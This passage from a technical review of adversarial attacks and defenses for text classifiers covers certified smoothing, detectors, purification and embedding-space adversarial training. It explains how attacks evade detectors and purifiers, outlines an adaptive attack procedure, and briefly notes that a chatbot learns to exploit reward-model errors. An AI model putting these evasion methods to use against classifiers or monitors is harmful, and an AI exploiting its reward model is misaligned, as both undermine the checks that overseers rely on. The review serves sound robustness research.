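The certified set can include changes that should alter the label. If RanMASK certifies the label "positive" for "a good film" against any change to one word, it must also label "a bad film" positive. Certifying more changes is therefore not always an improvement.

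The procedure sometimes abstains. SAFER issues no certificate if the margin is too small, and RanMASK's evaluation records "N/A" when the model mislabels the original text. A missing certificate doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, but a spam filter still has to classify the message, and a spammer can look for messages with close votes. In use, nobody knows the right label, so a certificate can show that the label is stable but not that it is correct.

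Substitution certificates also don't cover attacks that add, remove or move words. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to these operations, with a different kind of randomness for each.

| Operation | Random change to each copy | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replace words, favoring close synonyms | Total distance down the words' synonym lists |
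| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups | Total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffle all words and add noise to their embeddings | Places moved and distance between embeddings |
| Deletion | Blank out random words | Places moved and number of words deleted |

For reordering, the certified limit is the group size times the vote margin. With groups of 50 words and a vote of 90% to 10%, it is 50 × 0.8 = 40 places. Swapping two neighboring words moves each by one place, using two of the 40, so the certificate covers up to 20 such swaps. For substitution, closer synonyms use less of the limit, so an attacker who chooses them can change more words. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for five attacks on recurrent networks and BERT, and say that the insertion certificate can also cover the other operations.

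*CERT-ED* (2024) and *RS-Del* instead certify against edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions together. Edit distance is easier to interpret than a distance between embeddings, but a small edit can still change the correct label. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" is a single edit, and a model certified against that edit would have to give both versions the same label.

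## Defenses that detect or rewrite adversarial inputs

Some defenses act on the classifier's input and leave the classifier unchanged. A detector flags texts that show signs of alteration, so that the system can reject them, relabel them or send them to a person. Purification rewrites every text before classification to try to remove adversarial changes. Both can look very effective against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

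### Rare words

Word-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original and replacement words occur in the classifier's training data, and the table gives the median counts for AG News.

| Attack | Original words | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 |

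A classifier learns little about a word that appears only 18 times in 120,000 news items, so that word can easily cause an error. An attack that tries dozens of substitutes will often find such a word. BERT-Attack is an exception to this reliance on rare words, perhaps because its loose constraints let it find common words that work just as well.

The synonym lists themselves explain much of the pattern. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that even randomly chosen WordNet synonyms were typically about 25 times rarer than the words they replaced in IMDB reviews. PWWS's choices were about 7 times rarer. (Both figures leave out substitutes that never occur in the training data.)

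Their detector, FGWS, replaces each rare word in a text with its most frequent synonym or near neighbor, then checks whether the classifier has become less sure of its answer. If $X$ is the submitted text, $X'$ the version with common words and $y$ the label that the classifier gave $X$, FGWS raises an alarm when

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma,$$

where $f(\cdot)_y$ is the probability of $y$ and $\gamma$ is a threshold. For example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa labeled negative with 56.3% probability. FGWS turned the two odd words back into "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa then labeled the text positive with 99.9% probability. The probability of "negative" had fallen by about 56 points.

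Mozes and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. On IMDB, FGWS detected 76.4% of PWWS's adversarial examples and 81.5% of GeneticAttack's, while flagging 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On the shorter SST-2 sentences, it detected 65.6% of PWWS's examples and 57.0% of GeneticAttack's, while flagging 11.4% of unaltered sentences.

### Traces in the classifier's vectors

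A detector can also examine the classifier's representation of a text. BERT condenses a text into one vector of 768 numbers before classifying it. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, ranked the directions in this vector space by how much ordinary texts vary along them. The classifier relies mainly on the first few, so an attack has to move the vector along those. Raina and Gales expected the attack to also leave a trace, or residue, in lower-ranked directions that the classifier barely uses.

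The detector is a linear formula with 769 parameters, trained on equal numbers of original and adversarial texts. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are adversarial) with recall (the share of adversarial texts that are flagged), was 0.95 on AG News and 0.91 on IMDB, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 for FGWS. It needs adversarial examples for training, but they don't have to come from the attack it will face. A detector trained on word substitutions in tweets scored 0.84 on similar attacks and 0.81 on attacks that append three words.

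### Labels that random changes undo

The RS&V defense in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) relies on the fragility of adversarial examples. Wang, Xiong and He randomly hid 40% of the words in AG News texts. A convolutional network still labeled more than 90% of the ordinary texts correctly, and it now also got about half of TextFooler's adversarial examples right.

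RS&V makes 25 copies of a text, replaces 60% of the words in each (80% for IMDB) with random synonyms instead of blanks, and adds up the classifier's raw scores for each label across the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the submitted text, RS&V flags the text as adversarial and returns the label with the highest total.

RS&V flags an input when the model's label for it differs from the winning label among its random copies, but it returns the winning label either way. Its accuracy is therefore that of a classifier that averages over random copies, much like SAFER without the special training.

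### Wrong label and no alarm

If a system rejects suspicious texts, the attacker has to find an allowed text $x'$ that meets two conditions at once:

$$f(x') \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x') = 0,$$

where $D$ is 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. If the system relabels suspicious texts instead, as RS&V does, the attacker only needs the final label to be wrong. In both cases, the attack should query the whole system.

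Wang, Xiong and He tested a convolutional network for AG News against attacks that could query only the classifier and against attacks that could also query the detector. The table shows accuracy after relabeling in the two settings, in that order. HLA is the decision-based attack by Maheshwary and colleagues.

| Attack | No defense | FGWS, classifier only | FGWS, both | RS&V, classifier only | RS&V, both |
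|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

(A second table in the paper gives 34.8% for TextFooler with no defense, but the paper's average for the five attacks matches 24.8%.)

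FGWS loses between 27 and 34 percentage points when the attack can query it. This is probably because FGWS changes only words below its frequency threshold. If every substitute is a common word, FGWS leaves them all in place, the probability hardly changes, and FGWS doesn't flag the input. The attacker doesn't need to know this rule. When the attack tries a rare word, FGWS undoes the change and the score barely improves, so the search moves toward common words.

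Attacks that avoid rare words have fewer substitutes to choose from. Mozes and colleagues found that this weakened attacks considerably when they allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original words. That fits the table, where FGWS still does somewhat better than no defense. BERT-Attack would probably be weakened less, since its typical replacement is already common, but neither paper tested it against FGWS.

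RS&V's accuracy falls by at most 3.7 points and rises slightly under HLA, though the rise could be chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Wang, Xiong and He designed the test themselves. The result may also be a case of gradient masking, since they credit it to RS&V's randomness and report no attack that averages the scores over repeated queries.

The attacks used to evaluate RS&V also seem weak in general. Undefended BERT kept 61.3% accuracy on AG News under that evaluation's version of TextFooler, compared with 19.1% in the TextDefender benchmark. In TextDefender, SAFER kept at most 46.6% accuracy when the attack had access to its averaged scores. The models and constraints differ between the two evaluations, but a stronger attack could well bring RS&V's accuracy far below 85%.

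Raina and Gales tested the two conditions directly by having the attack reject any word that set off their detector. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to 19% on IMDB and from 65% to 16% on AG News. The detector clearly obstructs this attack, but the attack is stricter than it needs to be. Only the final text has to go undetected, yet the attack rejects every change that sets off the detector, even if a later change would have made the text pass. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also use its 769 parameters to choose words that cancel the residue.

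### Counting false alarms

A detector that flags everything catches every attack, so a robustness score has to include a cost for false alarms. If the system rejects flagged texts, a suitable score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } D(x_i)=0\big]\cdot\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i \text{ or } D(x')=1\big].$$

The first factor is 1 only if the system labels the original text correctly and does not flag it. The second is 1 only if the system either flags or correctly labels each allowed alteration. The score is therefore zero for a detector that flags everything, and it equals ordinary robust accuracy for a detector that flags nothing.

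Rejecting flagged inputs can considerably reduce the share of ordinary inputs that a system answers correctly. RoBERTa's clean accuracy on SST-2 is 94.9%, but FGWS flags 11.4% of unaltered sentences. If the system rejected them all, it would correctly answer between 83.5% and 88.6% of unaltered sentences, depending on how many of the flagged ones RoBERTa had misclassified. Relabeling reduces accuracy much less. When Mozes and colleagues replaced the rare words in every unaltered text, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 1.8 points on SST-2 and 0.2 on IMDB.

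F1 scores hide this drawback because researchers usually compute them on equal numbers of original and adversarial texts. On such a set, flagging everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67. One detector that Raina and Gales used for comparison flags texts to which a language model assigns low probability. It scored between 0.67 and 0.69, which is little or no better than flagging everything.

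Real attacks are also likely to be much rarer than ordinary texts. At FGWS's detection and false-alarm rates for PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews, about 89% of alarms are correct if half the reviews are adversarial. If only one in a hundred is adversarial, about 8% of alarms are correct. A detector's developers should therefore fix the threshold in advance on clean text and report the detection rate together with the false-alarm rate on separate clean text.

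### Masking and refilling words

Purification comes from work on images, where a defense adds random noise to a picture and then uses a generative model to remove it, ideally along with any adversarial change. The closest equivalent for text is to hide random words and have a language model fill the gaps. If an attacker has changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and the defense hides the first word, the model may fill the gap with a word like "great". But it may also choose "terrible", which reverses the meaning, so there is good reason to combine predictions from several rewritten copies.

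*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) describes a defense that makes ten copies of a text, hides some words, inserts extra blanks, and averages the classifier's probabilities over the refilled copies. The same BERT model fills the blanks and classifies the results, and its training includes shifted embeddings. The attacks targeted the whole system, including the rewriting step, and had access to the averaged probabilities. The defense raised accuracy under TextFooler from 2.8% to 51.0% on IMDB and from 19.4% to 34.9% on AG News.

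Rewriting a text once gives little protection. In a smaller test on 100 IMDB reviews, with 12 substitutes per word instead of 50 and no adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 10% for undefended BERT, 20% with a single rewriting, and 72% with an average over several rewritings. Rewriting also leaves many of the attack's changes in place. In one review, TextFooler turned "oil can not last forever" into "oils can not last endless". Only one of the four rewritten copies printed in the paper restored "forever", but the classifier labeled all four correctly. So the defense seems to work more by averaging over varied versions of the altered text than by recovering the original.

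*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) hides 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the input, fills the blanks with one BERT model, and classifies the copies with another. It uses no adversarial training. It combines the results in one of three ways: averaging the probabilities, reporting each class's share of the votes, or reporting 100% for the winning class and 0% for the rest. Gietz and Kalita generated new adversarial texts against each version of the full system, so the attacked system again included the rewriting step.

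On AG News under TextFooler, the three versions kept 53.5%, 69.3% and 84.0% accuracy. All three rewrite texts in the same way and have a clean accuracy of 95.6%, so most of the 30-point spread must come from how much information the output gives the attack, as with voting in SAFER and RanMASK. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that voting misleads greedy searches and call for attacks that can handle it. The 53.5% figure is the best indication of how much the rewriting itself helps, though it is only an upper bound on this system's robustness.

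MaskPure also adapts RanMASK's certificate, including the shortcut that weakens it. At the 30% masking rate used in the attacks, the certificate covers a one-word change for at least half of AG News texts.

Some defenses have a language model rewrite the whole text instead of filling in blanks. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) proposes using an instruction-following large language model for this. A fair attack on such a system has to run every candidate through the rewriter, so each query takes a lot of compute.

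### Denoising hidden vectors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, apply a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images by removing noise step by step. Their defense leaves the words alone and works on the vectors that BERT computes from them. During training, it mixes these vectors $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

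The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so later steps contain more noise. For example, at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$ the mixture is $0.9h + 0.44\epsilon$. A small extra layer learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the mixture. To classify a text, the system makes ten slightly noisy copies of the vectors, subtracts the predicted noise in five steps, and classifies the average of the copies.

The attacks queried this whole system, including the denoising. The table compares the three defenses on AG News under TextFooler, with up to 50 substitutes per word.

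| Defense | What the attack could see | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Song and Qiu | Average over copies | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| MaskPure | Average over copies | 16.5% | 53.5% |
| MaskPure | Winning class only | 16.5% | 84.0% |
| DiffuseDef | Scores from the averaged vectors | 10.2% | 84.5% |

The table isn't a fair ranking because the attacks had different limits. The DiffuseDef evaluation used TextDefender's constraints, with a minimum sentence similarity of 0.84, while Li, Song and Qiu set the minimum at 0.5 on AG News.

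DiffuseDef builds on FreeLB++, which by itself kept 54.7% accuracy under attack. Removing the denoising lowered DiffuseDef's accuracy from 84.5% to 57.1%, and using one copy instead of ten lowered it to 64.2%. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that random changes to the vectors make the scores uncertain, which hides from the attacker which words matter. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because averaging ten copies should reduce noise, yet it raised accuracy. Denoising could also flatten the scores, so that deleting or replacing a word barely changes them. Rescaling the model's confidence, as Raina, Tan and colleagues did, would help to test this.

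### Attacks through the purifier

In image classification, attackers have computed gradients through the purifier itself to find changes that will survive the cleaning. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, reviewed three purification defenses for text classifiers (the one by Li, Song and Qiu, MaskPure and DiffuseDef) and one for models that handle both images and text. They found that nobody had tested any of the four this way as of May 2026, when their search ended.

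DiffuseDef comes closest to an exception, because Li, Zhou and colleagues also ran two attacks with access to the model's parameters and gradients. Accuracy fell to 59.4% and 68.1% on AG News, compared with 84.5% under TextFooler, and to 50.3% and 28.2% on IMDB, compared with 82.1%. Most of these results are still well above those for FreeLB++ alone. The paper's main account of these attacks doesn't specify whether the gradients passed through the denoising steps. If they didn't, an attack that used gradients through those steps could lower accuracy further.

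Such an attack should be fairly easy to build for DiffuseDef, since its denoising is differentiable and the attacker can average the gradient over many noise draws. Defenses that mask and refill words are harder to attack this way because choosing a word has no useful gradient. An attacker could replace the chosen word with a weighted average of the candidates' embeddings, or compute the gradient as if the purifier did nothing, as Athalye and colleagues did for images. The result must still be turned into real words that meet the constraints, so a gradient attack won't necessarily beat a score-based one that repeats each query and averages the scores, and a convincing evaluation would include both.

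## What the evidence shows about embedding-trained models

Embedding-space adversarial training changes only how a classifier learns. A system that uses it needs no detector, rewriting or random copies at test time. Li and colleagues treat this training as a defense, on the reasoning that a model that has practiced on shifted word vectors should make fewer mistakes when someone replaces words. The step from vectors to words depends on three assumptions:

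1. The shifts in training reach as far as the vectors of valid substitutes.
2. The training program finds shifts that are close to the worst ones within its limit.
3. The attacks that measure the result would find most of the remaining errors.

When embedding training limits the size of the shifts it makes to word vectors, a text attack that swaps one word for another may move the vector farther than any shift the model trained on. *FreeLB* describes its embedding adversary as "strictly stronger" than one that works on text, because it can make changes that no text can. That would be true if the shifts had no size limit.

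### How far the shifts reach

Li and colleagues trained BERT using two methods and several limits on the length of the embedding shift. PGD (projected gradient descent) updates the model at the last shifted point, while FreeLB averages the updates over all the points along the way.

| Method | Limit $\epsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
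| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 or none | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 or none | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

(The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test, but the clean accuracies match AG News.)

Larger limits help against TextFooler. Against BERT-Attack, they help PGD but not FreeLB. One of the PGD figures must be wrong, because the paper pairs 45.2% accuracy under TextFooler with an attack success rate of 55.3%, which would require a clean accuracy of 101%. If the success rate is right, the accuracy was about 43%, and raising the limit above 0.1 did not help PGD against TextFooler.

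A limit of 1 gives the same results as no limit because the shift never gets that long. Each step moves the shift by the step size $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps from a starting shift $\delta_0$,

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \|\delta_{t-1}\| + \alpha \le \dots \le \|\delta_0\| + t\alpha.$$

Without projection, the number of steps therefore limits how large the shift can get. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, give TextDefender's default settings as five steps of 0.03 from a random starting shift of 0.05, for a maximum of 0.20. Thirty such steps could reach 0.95 only if they all pointed the same way.

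Whether that is far enough depends on the distances between word vectors. The limit applies to the text as a whole, so the shifts $\delta_i$ of the individual words have to share it:

$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2}$$

Replacing $m$ words with substitutes at distance $d$ produces a total shift of $d\sqrt{m}$. Li and colleagues don't report how far apart synonyms are in BERT, but assuming vectors of length 1 gives a rough idea. If a word and its substitute have a cosine similarity of 0.9, they are about 0.45 apart, and a limit of 1 allows at most five such substitutions. A limit of 0.1 allows a single substitution only if the cosine similarity is at least 0.995, and a limit of 0.01 requires at least 0.99995.

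If BERT's vectors are close to this length, the smaller limits exclude almost all synonyms. Yet PGD achieved most or all of its gain with a limit of 0.1 or less. This suggests that the training works at least partly by making the model less sensitive to changes in its input generally, and that covering the attacker's words matters less than the first assumption implies. A direct test would check whether the model resists an attack's substitutions better when they fall inside the limit than when they fall outside it.

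A ball also fits a set of synonyms poorly. Dong and colleagues point out that it tends to be either too small to include all the synonyms or so large that it includes many other words. If a ball around "good" included "bad", training would teach the model to classify "a bad film" as positive. Clean accuracy might not reveal this, so a careful evaluation would also include small edits that change the correct label.

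In Dong and colleagues' tests on SNLI, a simple model that adds up word vectors kept 15.4% accuracy under PWWS with ordinary training, 16.7% with training on embeddings shifted within a ball, and 75.1% with ASCC, which trains on mixtures of known synonyms. The comparison favors ASCC, because ASCC had the attacker's synonym list and the ball method was the early one by Miyato and colleagues. But part of ASCC's advantage may come from adjusting the vectors of all the substitutes in a mixture, whereas a shift within a ball has no connection to any other word's vector.

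Some changes lie outside the ball whatever its radius. The shift has one row for each word or word piece in the original text, so it can't represent an inserted word, a deleted word, or a typo that makes BERT split a word into a different number of pieces.

### More steps

More steps let the shift travel farther and give the program more chances to find a damaging direction. When Li and colleagues removed the limit and varied the number of steps, clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both PGD and FreeLB. Accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that very long shifts produce inputs too unlike the originals to learn from.

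The experiment can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of a better search. Comparing 10 steps of size 0.03 with 30 steps of size 0.01 would separate them, because both can move at most 0.3 in total.

*FreeLB* gives some reason to worry about the search, citing a finding that PGD training with few steps leaves a very uneven loss around each input, which a stronger attack can exploit. Dropout causes another problem because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If different parts are off at each step, each step raises the loss of a different network. FreeLB therefore keeps the same parts off for all the steps on a text. *FreeLB* reports that the loss near an input rose less after FreeLB training than after PGD training, which is a useful check as long as the attack used to measure the rise is stronger than the one used in training.

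A better search makes training slower. Wang and Lin found that with five steps, PGD training took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary training, and FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long.

### The best case for the defense

FreeLB++, the version of FreeLB without a limit, raised BERT's accuracy under attack by 14.6 to 37.6 points across all six of TextDefender's tests. It also slightly raised clean accuracy on both datasets. It needed no synonym list or examples from the attacks, and it has no random step or vote at test time that could hide the model's scores from an attacker. Because it did this well against three attacks, it probably didn't overfit to one of them.

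The success of adversarial training in image classification carries over only partly to text. Image models were trained against the same small shifts an attacker could make, whereas text models are trained against small shifts in embedding vectors as a substitute for the word changes an attacker can make. The image results therefore support claims about robustness to shifted vectors more than claims about robustness to changed words.

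Other evaluations have found much smaller gains. Wang and Lin trained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four datasets of short texts or sentence pairs and attacked them with TextFooler. FreeLB changed accuracy under attack by between −1.4 and +9.2 points, with an average gain of 1.8. PGD gained 1.4 points on average but lost 4.6 in one case. Training used the default five steps, so shifts could reach only 0.20 despite a nominal limit of 1. The results are therefore strong evidence against ordinary FreeLB and PGD, but weak evidence against the 30-step version. The difference between encoders may also come from the scale of their word vectors, which FreeLB doesn't rescale, so the same shift may be large for one model and tiny for another.

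Raina and colleagues found modest gains for FreeLB on short film reviews with DeBERTa. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 19.5% under TextFooler, from 31.4% to 32.5% under BAE, and from 20.4% to 24.6% under PWWS. It also rose from 20.1% to 24.5% under DeepWordBug, which makes typos, so the gains carried over a little to changes that the training didn't represent. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

A model trained using PGD with gradient normalization seemed to reach 58.0% accuracy under TextFooler, but its accuracy fell to 17.7% once the attacker rescaled the model's confidence. Li and colleagues don't report this check for FreeLB++. The check would take little compute, and FreeLB++ might well pass it.

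### Attacks that follow the gradient

TextDefender's three attacks see only the model's outputs. An attacker with a copy of the model can also compute gradients, as the training program does. HotFlip, an early attack of this kind, estimates how much a substitution would raise the loss from the gradient at the original word:

$$\mathcal{L}(w') - \mathcal{L}(w) \approx (v_{w'} - v_w) \cdot \nabla_{v_w}\mathcal{L}$$

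Here $v_w$ and $v_{w'}$ are the vectors of the old and new words. If the substitution moves the vector by (0.3, −0.1) and the gradient is (2, 1), the predicted rise in loss is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The attack can use this estimate to rank many substitutes without querying the model about each one, but the estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between the two vectors.

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more thorough gradient attack. The attack assigns each word a probability of being replaced and each candidate replacement a probability of being chosen. It then draws 20 altered texts, averages their gradients and adjusts the probabilities. Because it evaluates real texts at every step, it doesn't have to rely on the straight-line estimate. It can change up to a quarter of the text and restart up to ten times. The candidates come from BERT, and a WordNet filter removes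 antonyms.

The table shows accuracy on SST-2 for BERT with different training, with AdvGLUE's fixed examples in the last column.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | TextGrad | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 6.0% | 30.6% |
| PGD | 92.3% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 10.2% | 36.8% |
| FreeLB | 93.5% | 26.2% | 14.7% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 27.8% |
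| On TextFooler's examples | 88.2% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 16.0% | 54.9% |
| On TextGrad's examples | 80.4% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 50.6% | 53.5% |

FreeLB gains about 10 points under TextFooler but only 1.3 under TextGrad. Its 2.8-point loss on AdvGLUE is probably noise, since all the scores in that column fit a test set of 144 sentences, which would make the loss four sentences. Training on real altered texts gives more robustness, but it lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 13 points, a drop that FreeLB avoids.

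An attack isn't strong just because it uses gradients. HotFlip succeeded on 56.1% of inputs against ordinary BERT and 23.8% against FreeLB, so a test with HotFlip alone would have made FreeLB look like an excellent defense. For GBDA, the gradient attack that Guo and others introduced in 2021, the rates were 85.7% and 67.4%. TextGrad's success rate barely fell, from 93.5% to 92.2%. HotFlip probably did worse against FreeLB because embedding training flattens the loss close to each word, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss at a synonym some distance away.

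However, many of TextGrad's successful attacks aren't valid. Four people labeled altered reviews from 100 successful attacks, and their labels matched the original only 43.5% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so many of the substitutions must have reversed the sentiment despite the filter. If the same share of successes is valid for both models, accuracy under valid attacks is about 55% for ordinary BERT and 56% for FreeLB. Both models are more robust than the table shows, but FreeLB still has almost no advantage.

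Hou and colleagues removed the limit on the shift, as FreeLB++ does, but trained FreeLB on SST-2 with just two steps of 0.1, so their results don't show how well the 30-step version would do. That version did poorly under the two gradient attacks in the DiffuseDef evaluation, which is a bad sign, though those tests lacked several parts of a full adaptive evaluation.

### An adaptive test for embedding-trained models

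An attacker who knows that a model trained on short shifts spread over the whole text should do the opposite, and make a few large jumps to valid synonyms whose vectors are far away. A test built on this idea could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the allowed changes in advance, and draw substitutes from several sources so that the set includes distant synonyms as well as near neighbors.
2. Search this set with TextGrad, GBDA and HotFlip, and also with a beam search that uses only the model's scores. Rescale the model's confidence first.
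3. Submit altered texts that fooled an ordinarily trained BERT. The defense may have weakened the signal these attacks follow without correcting the errors.
4. Increase the number of steps, restarts and queries until the success rate levels off.
5. Test typos, insertions and deletions separately, since they fall outside a claim about word substitution.
6. Have people label the successful texts without seeing the originals, and count an input as lost if any attack found a valid adversarial example.

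An undefended model should go through the same procedure, with the same people judging both sets of texts. Without that comparison, a low score could reflect the difficulty of the test. The test should also cover several training runs with different numbers of steps, since the existing results for five and 30 steps differ greatly.

An attack's search budget can greatly change its measured success rate. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a search model to resist typos and simple word edits, then attacked it with such edits. With up to 128 steps, the attack succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the undefended model. With a wider search of up to 512 steps, the rates were 78.0% and 99.7%. This model didn't train on shifted embeddings, but a larger budget could have the same effect on one that did.

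### Larger models and other kinds of attack

Tamber and colleagues also tested embedding-space training on three models that score texts. They used a BERT-sized retriever, which finds passages relevant to a query, a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters, which puts those passages in order, and a reward model with 3 billion parameters, which rates a chatbot's answers. During training, they perturbed the embeddings with a single gradient step, kept within a small ball.

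The attacks edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first, or a bad answer until it outscored a good one. In the table, the first three columns of results show the average number of steps this took before and after the training, counting failures as 512. The last column shows the share of cases in which adding an unrelated sentence raised a good text's score.

| Model | Typos and simple word edits | HotFlip swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Added sentence |
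|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 63 → 80 | 16 → 17 | 34 → 36 | 31.2% → 28.2% |
| Reranker | 122 → 168 | 62 → 76 | 88 → 91 | 21.1% → 20.1% |
| Reward model | 98 → 148 | 94 → 123 | 49 → 66 | 2.3% → 2.0% |

Robustness carried over to all three kinds of edit, including typos, and the models performed as well as before or slightly better on their ordinary tasks. But the gains in robustness were small, and the edits still succeeded at least 89% of the time in every case, so the training mostly delayed the attack. In some of these successes, the higher ranking may have been correct, because nothing stopped the edits from making a passage relevant. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a question about caffeine after the edits had added several mentions of coffee.

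Embedding training did not reliably protect against added text. The reward model in the table improved slightly, but versions with weaker and stronger training were fooled by added sentences about 4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the undefended model. Training on examples of added sentences reduced the rate to 0.03%. These results fit the limits of embedding training, since shifting the existing vectors can't represent new words.

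Tamber and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that embedding-space training often makes chat models more resistant to several families of attack, but usually somewhat less useful in general. They also describe a method that adds paraphrased attacks to the training, which increases resistance further but often with a similar loss of usefulness.

The paper's best results came from training on shifted embeddings together with typos, HotFlip swaps and added text. For the reward model, this cut the success rate of typos and simple word edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, and that of HotFlip from 95.3% to 64.7%. Swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

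They then trained chatbots using larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters. This is a natural adaptive test because a chatbot learns whatever raises its score, including ways to exploit the reward model's errors. An AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with the robust reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 39.9%, with the rest tied. The robust reward model had all four kinds of training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the shifted embeddings.
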